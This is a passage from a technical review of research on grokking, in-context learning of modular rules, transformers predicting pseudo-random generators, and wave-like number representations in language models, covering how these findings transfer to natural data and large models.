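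The six-block results would fit this picture if 256 rules is between the two thresholds. They cannot show whether 512 is above the second threshold, because a model that still generalizes after 200,000 steps might stop generalizing later. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar temporary phase for a simple model of documents, and this phase also lasts longer when the training tasks are more diverse. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

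The spread of the training tasks may matter as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies how widely the training tasks are spread over a sphere of possible tasks. Models of every depth tested generalized to distant tasks only once the spread reached an angle of about 120 degrees. The modular experiments hardly test this effect. If the rectangles are placed at random, 64 of them cover nearly every value of a and b, so most new rules combine coefficients that already appeared in training.

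### From matching ratios to combining examples

He and colleagues identify two methods that solve new rules without computing a or b. The first, Ratio Matching, looks for an example whose input is a multiple of the question's. In the case modulo 7, (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so its answer is 3 × 1 = 3. This method fails on (3, 4), which is not a multiple of either example. The second, Modular Regression, combines examples:

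$$(3, 4) = 2\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, 2), \qquad z = 2 \times 5 + 1 \times 1 = 11 \equiv 4 \pmod 7.$$

To see which method the models used, the researchers gave them a few examples of the unseen rule (6, 6) and then asked about all 841 input pairs. After one example, the two-block and four-block models both answered correctly for multiples of that example, as Ratio Matching predicts. After about ten, the four-block model was nearly perfect, while the two-block model still relied mainly on matching. At p = 29 there are 30 possible ratios, so matching alone can answer about 29 percent of the questions after ten random examples and about 65 percent after 31, which is a full prompt.

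The attention heads show how the models could compare ratios. In the two-block model, one head in the first block attends only to the current position and the two before it, which keeps it within a triple. Plotted in two dimensions, its outputs for the pairs (x, y) form a circle made of smaller circles, with 28 positions on each. The numbers are ordered by discrete logarithm, rather than by value as in networks that learn only addition. This order suits the task because it turns dividing y by x into subtracting angles. A head in the second block then attends to earlier examples, and its attention pattern changes with the rule. These structures deteriorate in models trained on too few rules.

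The small two-layer networks inside the blocks (MLPs) seem to do the division. Their neurons respond to the inputs in regular patterns, and in the third block of the four-block model, pairs with the same ratio y/x produce similar outputs. The final block's outputs change when the model changes method. After two examples, they are nearly identical for all pairs except those whose ratio matches an example. With more examples, they are similar for pairs with the same value of ax + by.

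The evidence for the addition step is weaker. He and colleagues found no clear sign of it in the MLPs, and inferred it mainly from the four-block model's correct answers and the pattern in its last block. Tests with wrong answers in the prompt provide some indirect support. In long prompts, the four-block model tolerated about 40 percent wrong answers, as one would expect if it pools many examples, whereas a few errors made the two-block model fail.

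### Predicting congruential generators

Some generators of random-looking numbers also follow a hidden modular rule. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last by

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + c \bmod m.$$

*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to continue such sequences and tested them on unseen values of a and c. With m fixed at 2,048, one layer with one attention head was enough, so handling unseen rules in context does not always require two blocks.

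This task is easier because the sequences contain shorter cycles. With m = 8, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the generator produces 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6. These numbers repeat every two steps modulo 2 and every four steps modulo 4. A model that looks back four steps can therefore copy the next number's remainder modulo 4, which gives its last two binary digits, without knowing a or c.

The trained transformer used this shortcut. Its accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its attention was strongest at the position that was the largest available power of two steps back. When Tao and colleagues hid every position except the one with the most attention, the model could still predict the lower digits but not the higher ones.

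The shortcut needs far more data than the algebra. When m is a known power of two and the sequence has its full period, the first three numbers always determine the rule. In the example, they are 1, 0 and 3, with differences of −1 and 3, so a is −3, or 5 modulo 8, and c is 0 − 5 = −5, or 3 modulo 8. The transformers, however, needed sequences whose length grew roughly as $m^{1/4}$, for moduli up to $2^{32}$. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a transformer has recovered a and c.

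The transformers needed at least three layers to handle unseen moduli. Different heads grouped numbers by their remainders modulo different primes. For m = 2,352, which is 16 × 3 × 49, disabling one head destroyed the model's ability to predict digits in base 7, but it still predicted digits in bases 2 and 3 better than chance. Another head attended to the largest numbers so far in the sequence, which gives an estimate of m. When Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output on a sequence with m = 1,024, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024. These interventions are stronger evidence than the patterns in the ax + by models. Tao and colleagues caution that a minimum depth may reflect what training can find and not what a network can represent. The same caution applies to the two-block minimum.

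*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) extended the work to permuted congruential generators, which scramble and shorten each number before output. For m = $2^{16}$, training on about 0.2 percent of the possible pairs (a, c) was enough to predict sequences from unseen pairs, so a transformer does not always need close to 30 percent of the rules. It did need a longer context, of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{m}$ numbers. For m = $2^{20}$ and above, training failed within the available steps unless it began with a smaller modulus. The version in the widely used NumPy software library has a 128-bit state, far larger than those in these experiments.

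### Symbols whose meaning changes

In all these tasks, each number means the same thing in every prompt, so a network can store its place on a circle. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed this possibility by randomly changing the meanings of its 16 symbols between prompts. Each prompt contains up to 200 products from small groups, written with these symbols. A four-layer transformer trained on groups of up to ten elements was nearly perfect on eight-element groups left out of training, even when the prompt contained neither the required product nor the same product with its factors swapped.

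This transformer copied products from the prompt where it could, including products in the reverse order. It also recognized the identity element and eliminated impossible answers. It did not use Fourier features. As an example of elimination, suppose a group has three elements, p, q and r, and the prompt shows pq = r and pr = p. Each element appears once in every row of a Cayley table, so pp must be q. On questions that copying could not answer, recognizing the identity would solve about 29 percent and elimination another 39 percent, averaged over prompt lengths.

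The model was much less accurate, at about 60 percent, when it had to chain products using associativity, (ab)c = a(bc). It had thus learned some consequences of the group rules better than it had learned associativity.

Todd and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by transplanting activity between prompts. In the copying test, transplanting one head's output raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head copied false products that the researchers had inserted.

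### Is this skill composition?

He et al. describe their results as skill composition, which could mean combining examples from the prompt or combining rules learned in training. Both methods they identify combine examples from the prompt, and neither needs a stored rule. They write that the model solves new rules by combining training rules it has already solved, as in the sum of (4, 1) and (5, 2), but their experiments do not show this.

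The phrase fits better if the skills are operations. He et al. list three: representing numbers in a suitable form, multiplying them and adding them. The four-block model's answers require something equivalent to multiplication followed by addition. However, the researchers derived these skills from the formula for the solution and never trained or tested them separately. The evidence supports describing the computation as composition, but it does not show that the model learned separate skills first and then learned to combine them.

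*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks built from a series of T operations with D choices for each, which gives $D^T$ tasks. It proves that training on roughly D tasks, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough to generalize to all of them. If a and b count as two choices among 29 values, the 256 rules in the modular experiment are about nine times D. The comparison is loose because the transformers in the paper's parity test wrote out intermediate steps.

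Liu, Xu and colleagues set a stricter test in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025). Their prompts demonstrate two simple tasks separately, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping two words, and give a few examples of both together. The model must then do both. They tested 12 open language models, including several Llama and Mistral models, on nine such pairs. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually hurt. For one model with 13 billion weights, average accuracy fell by 7.5 percent as the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two tasks.

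These failures are consistent with the modular results. Every example in a modular prompt follows the rule that the question requires, so the transformer never has to decide which example demonstrates which step. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the simple examples as combined ones with the missing steps marked, so deciding this seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

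## How far do the findings carry over to natural data and large models?

The features found in small networks carry over best, since language models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers, months and weekdays with waves. There is weaker evidence that large models add with the same algorithm or go through the same stages of training. The quantitative laws, such as the formulas for the delay and the training fraction, have little support so far outside small tables. Each of these claims needs a separate test, because a large model could have the same features as a small network but use them differently.

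### Waves in language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers ran from 0 to 260, and the model answered 99.74 percent of the withheld questions correctly. Its scores for the possible answers contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and also much slower waves.

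For 15 + 93, the fast waves favor every answer that ends in 8, such as 98, 108 and 118, and the slow waves favor answers near 108. Together they single out the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues filtered each kind of wave out of the model's attention layers, its MLPs, or both, and measured accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
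| Fast (periods up to about 10) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 without slow waves in its MLPs, and errors smaller than 6 without fast waves in attention. The MLPs therefore mainly estimate the size of the sum, while attention mainly supplies its remainders modulo small numbers, so this model uses modular addition as one part of ordinary addition.

The waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from random weights, it developed no fast waves and reached 94.44 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95 percent accuracy from random weights, but 100 percent in all five runs when its number vectors were copied from a pretrained model and held fixed.

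Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, none fine-tuned on addition. They found that the models represent each number from 0 to 99 approximately as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether GPT-J, one of the three, uses the helix, they changed the first number in a sum and then inserted the helix point for the original number. This raised the original answer's score 86 percent as much as inserting the model's own vector for that number did. Using a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it 37 percent as much.

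The helix misses some information about numbers. For multiplication by 1.5, it had only 66 percent of the effect of the original vector. On that task and two others, including integer division, a general-purpose compression of the vectors worked better.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in Mistral and Llama models. It tested the models on questions such as "Four months from January is", with 49 prompts for weekdays and 144 for months. These questions amount to addition modulo 7 and 12, but neither model could do the same sums when they were written as plain modular arithmetic. GPT-2 also had the circular representations but failed the calendar questions. Finding such a representation in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model can calculate with it.

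### Where the waves come from

Word statistics can produce these circles without any calculation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the number of months between them. So in a table of these frequencies, each row is roughly a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, for the same reason as in Wang and colleagues' derivation for modular addition. Karkada and colleagues proved that word vectors learned only from these frequencies take the form of waves, and their predicted curves closely matched the vectors in large language models.

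Months that are close together in the year appear together most often, so the slowest wave is the strongest and the months lie around the circle in calendar order. In addition modulo a prime, all nonzero frequencies are equivalent, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor leaves the addition table unchanged but turns one frequency into another. A network's random starting weights can therefore determine which frequencies it uses.

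The circle of months persisted even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words also depends on the time of year, so the months' relations to those words preserve the circle.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that representations of numbers had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word vectors they examined. The same waves appeared even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

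A strong wave of period 10 does not guarantee that a model can easily read a number's last digit. A model could represent each number by its last digit plus B times the number formed by the other digits. The wave is equally strong whether B is 0.001 or 100. If B is 0.001, then 3, 13 and 23 become 3, 3.001 and 3.002, well separated from numbers ending in 4. If B is 100, they become 3, 103 and 203, and numbers with all the other endings fall between them.

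Fu and colleagues found this difference in trained models. They trained several networks with about 300 million weights on the same text and fitted linear classifiers to predict each number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet 78. An LSTM stayed near 0, although its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, helped the LSTM learn separable digits.

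Changing the training text revealed which statistics matter:

| Training text for the transformer | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random with their usual frequencies | about 0 |

The waves still appeared after all these changes, but the last digit became readable only when the text preserved relations between numbers and words or between different numbers. The model trained on the original text, which kept these relations, also later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers faster than the one trained on random numbers.

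Addition itself can also produce readable digits if the sums wrap around. The tokenizer in these experiments splits long numbers into groups of three digits. In 456,789 + 111,222 = 568,011, the last group is 789 + 222 modulo 1,000, which is 11, with 1 to carry. A model trained on such sums therefore has to do modular addition in every group. Fu and colleagues trained models on them with two optimizers, and with either one the models developed readable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, and the features varied between optimizers and random seeds. This result also fits with Zhou and colleagues finding no fast waves in the GPT-2-XL they trained from random weights.

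### Do large models use the same algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three of their models use the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. A helix for a + b fits the activity well at the final position, where the model produces its answer. In GPT-J, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly build this helix, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into scores for the possible answers.

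However, they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The dispute over Clocks and Pizzas in small networks is about that step. Both algorithms end with waves in a + b, so finding such waves late in the computation does not show which one a model uses. The results do support the broader claim that these models use waves to add.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead attributes language models' arithmetic to a collection of narrow heuristics, each implemented by particular neurons. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6, and the tokens whose scores it raises most include 5, 05 and 005. On this account, the correct answer gets the highest score because many such neurons add to it, and the model uses no single general procedure.

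The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximate the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, together with linear terms. Such a sum can peak for results that end in a particular digit or fall within a small range, so a neuron that reads the helix could look like a narrow heuristic. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved about 75 percent of the neurons' performance, so other mechanisms may also contribute. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that a model may combine the Clock with other methods.

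Calendar questions provide clearer evidence against rotation around a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered all the questions that stayed within the year, such as three months after June, but only 55.0 percent of those that went past December, such as three months after November. Passing December would make no difference if the model rotated around a circle of 12 months. Accuracy fell as the sum before wrapping grew. This suggests that, for the November question, the model first adds 3 and 11 as ordinary numbers and then often fails to convert 14 into February. Ordinary addition fits the helix, whose circles have periods suited to decimal numbers and not to a 12-month year.

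### Grokking on images

The best-known example of delayed generalization in Liu and colleagues' *Omnigrok* uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They multiplied the network's usual starting weights by more than four and trained it on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training set, but only to about 80 percent.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) argue that this delay has a different cause from the one in modular addition. They divide a network into its final layer, the readout, and the earlier layers, which compute the features. At various points in training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the features and compared it with the network's own readout. In the MNIST example, the new classifier's accuracy fell before the delayed rise, so the features were getting worse. The network's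 own readout was also overfitting much more than the new classifier.

The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data, so Chou and colleagues call the MNIST example spurious grokking. It still meets the usual definition of grokking, which concerns only timing. Their control changed both settings at once, so it does not separate the effect of large starting weights from that of scarce data.

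In addition modulo 113 and multiplication in $S_5$, by contrast, the features improved before test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues measured the fewest random directions they could keep and still separate the answers with a linear classifier. Across their algorithmic tasks, between 5 and 50 percent of the improvement on test data came before grokking began. Meanwhile, changes to the readout favored the training examples. These results modify the simplest kernel-regime account, in which the features stay fixed until the network begins to generalize.

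### The same features without a delay

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grok with networks that learn steadily, keeping the data, architecture and regularization the same and varying only the size of the starting weights. One task was addition modulo 113, with 70 percent of the table used for training. The other was to decide whether images from the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, were ordered or disordered. Each image was a 16 × 16 grid in which every square points up or down.

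In both tasks, grokking and steady learning led to the same features. For addition, neurons concentrated on single frequencies. Their average concentration was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, where 0.5 is typical of one frequency's sine and cosine. For the Ising images, neurons tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighboring squares disagree. Networks can therefore learn Fourier features without a delay, so finding these features in a language model does not imply that it grokked.

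The networks differed in how many weights they needed. Some steadily trained addition networks kept most of their accuracy after Manning-Coe and colleagues removed 95 percent of the weights. This advantage appeared only in certain settings and disappeared when the batch size increased from 64 to 200. In the most compressible networks, the Fourier pattern began to break down.

The stages of training also differed between tasks. In modular addition, the waves became clearer during the plateau before test accuracy rose, as Nanda and colleagues had found. In the Ising task, the neurons' relation to energy hardly changed during the plateau, while weight decay shrank the weights. Accuracy curves can therefore show the same delay whether or not the measured features are improving.

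### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Pretraining differs from training on a modular table because a language model sees most of its text only about once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) therefore had to redefine grokking to study OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training example as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they instruction-tuned ten saved versions of the model and tested each on mathematics, code, and commonsense and specialist questions.

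Li and colleagues found no single moment when the model memorized most of its data or suddenly generalized. They then matched groups of training examples with similar benchmark questions. In each pair they present, training loss leveled off before accuracy on the matching questions jumped. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking.

Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the point from which the model's answers remained correct, so the grouping itself tends to produce a jump in each group's accuracy at that point. Ten saved versions of the model also give only a rough idea of timing. And as Li and colleagues acknowledge, if the loss on an example is already low before the model has seen it, the model has not memorized the example in the usual sense.

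Better evidence for continued learning comes from inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. After the loss on a group of examples had settled, the choice of experts became more similar between examples and more consistent from layer to layer. These changes correlated strongly with benchmark scores but may not have caused the improvement.

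Local grokking resembles an earlier suggestion by Gromov that learning a natural task may involve many small, hidden jumps in accuracy. If a model learns thousands of narrow skills, each at a different time, its average accuracy can rise smoothly even if every skill appears suddenly. This would explain why grokking is easy to see in a task with one rule. To test this explanation, researchers would need to define the skills before looking at when the model learns them.

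Fu and colleagues followed one such ability through pretraining. The waves in the number vectors grew smoothly, as did how well remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 could be read out. This is a counterexample to sudden transitions for one set of features, but the skills that use those features could still improve suddenly.

### Do the quantitative laws hold?

The law for the number of frequencies does not carry over directly. For a modulus of 1,000, McCracken and colleagues' formula gives seven random frequencies, using the margin and probability from their earlier example. Language models instead tend to use periods that follow from the way people write numbers. Fu and colleagues tested this by training models on six-digit addition in different bases. In base 10, classifiers recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly from the models' vectors, and in base 15 they did the same for remainders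 modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the strong frequencies varied and the classifiers performed at chance.

Larger starting weights lengthened the delay in both of Manning-Coe and colleagues' tasks, but the size at which grokking began did not carry over. It was about 0.4 times the standard size for modular addition and 3 times for the Ising images. Truong and colleagues' formula for the delay is harder to apply to pretraining, because it starts from the weight norm at the moment of memorization, and a model trained on new text at every step has no single such moment.

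### What natural data lack

Five properties of modular tables are rare in natural data, and different findings depend on them:

| Property | What depends on it | Where researchers have relaxed it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed table of inputs | Exact test accuracy, and thresholds stated as a share of the table | Fu and colleagues' nine-digit sums, and the long sums studied for cryptanalysis |
| Exact symmetry | Proofs that neurons settle on pure waves or single irreps | Karkada and colleagues' word statistics, where the symmetry is approximate |
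| Uniform sampling | The inference from a wave in the weights to a learned rule | Fu and colleagues' models, trained on text with unequal number frequencies |
| Correct labels | The advantage of one rule that fits every training example | Doshi and colleagues' tables with wrong answers |
| One rule | A single jump in test accuracy | Rules inferred from prompts, and Li and colleagues' study of pretraining |

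Pretraining also violates an assumption of one of the strongest results about data, Mohamadi and colleagues' proof about the kernel regime. The proof assumes that the numbers are interchangeable before training, but pretrained number vectors already distinguish them. Data requirements measured with arbitrary symbols therefore may not apply to a model that starts with useful representations.

Wrong labels can also do more damage than they did to Doshi and colleagues' networks, which still learned the rule. Chou and colleagues studied a case of epoch-wise double descent, in which label noise made test accuracy fall during training and later recover. The features got worse during the fall. A new linear classifier fitted to them predicted the clean labels better than the network did, so the readout also contributed to the errors. Neither problem occurred without the label noise.

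Relaxing one property at a time doesn't show how the properties interact. Text has unequal frequencies, approximate symmetries and many rules at once, and a model may learn a common rule from thousands of examples while memorizing the few examples of a rare one. Even on code, where the rules are exact, some models failed at state tracking when the text showed the state only occasionally.
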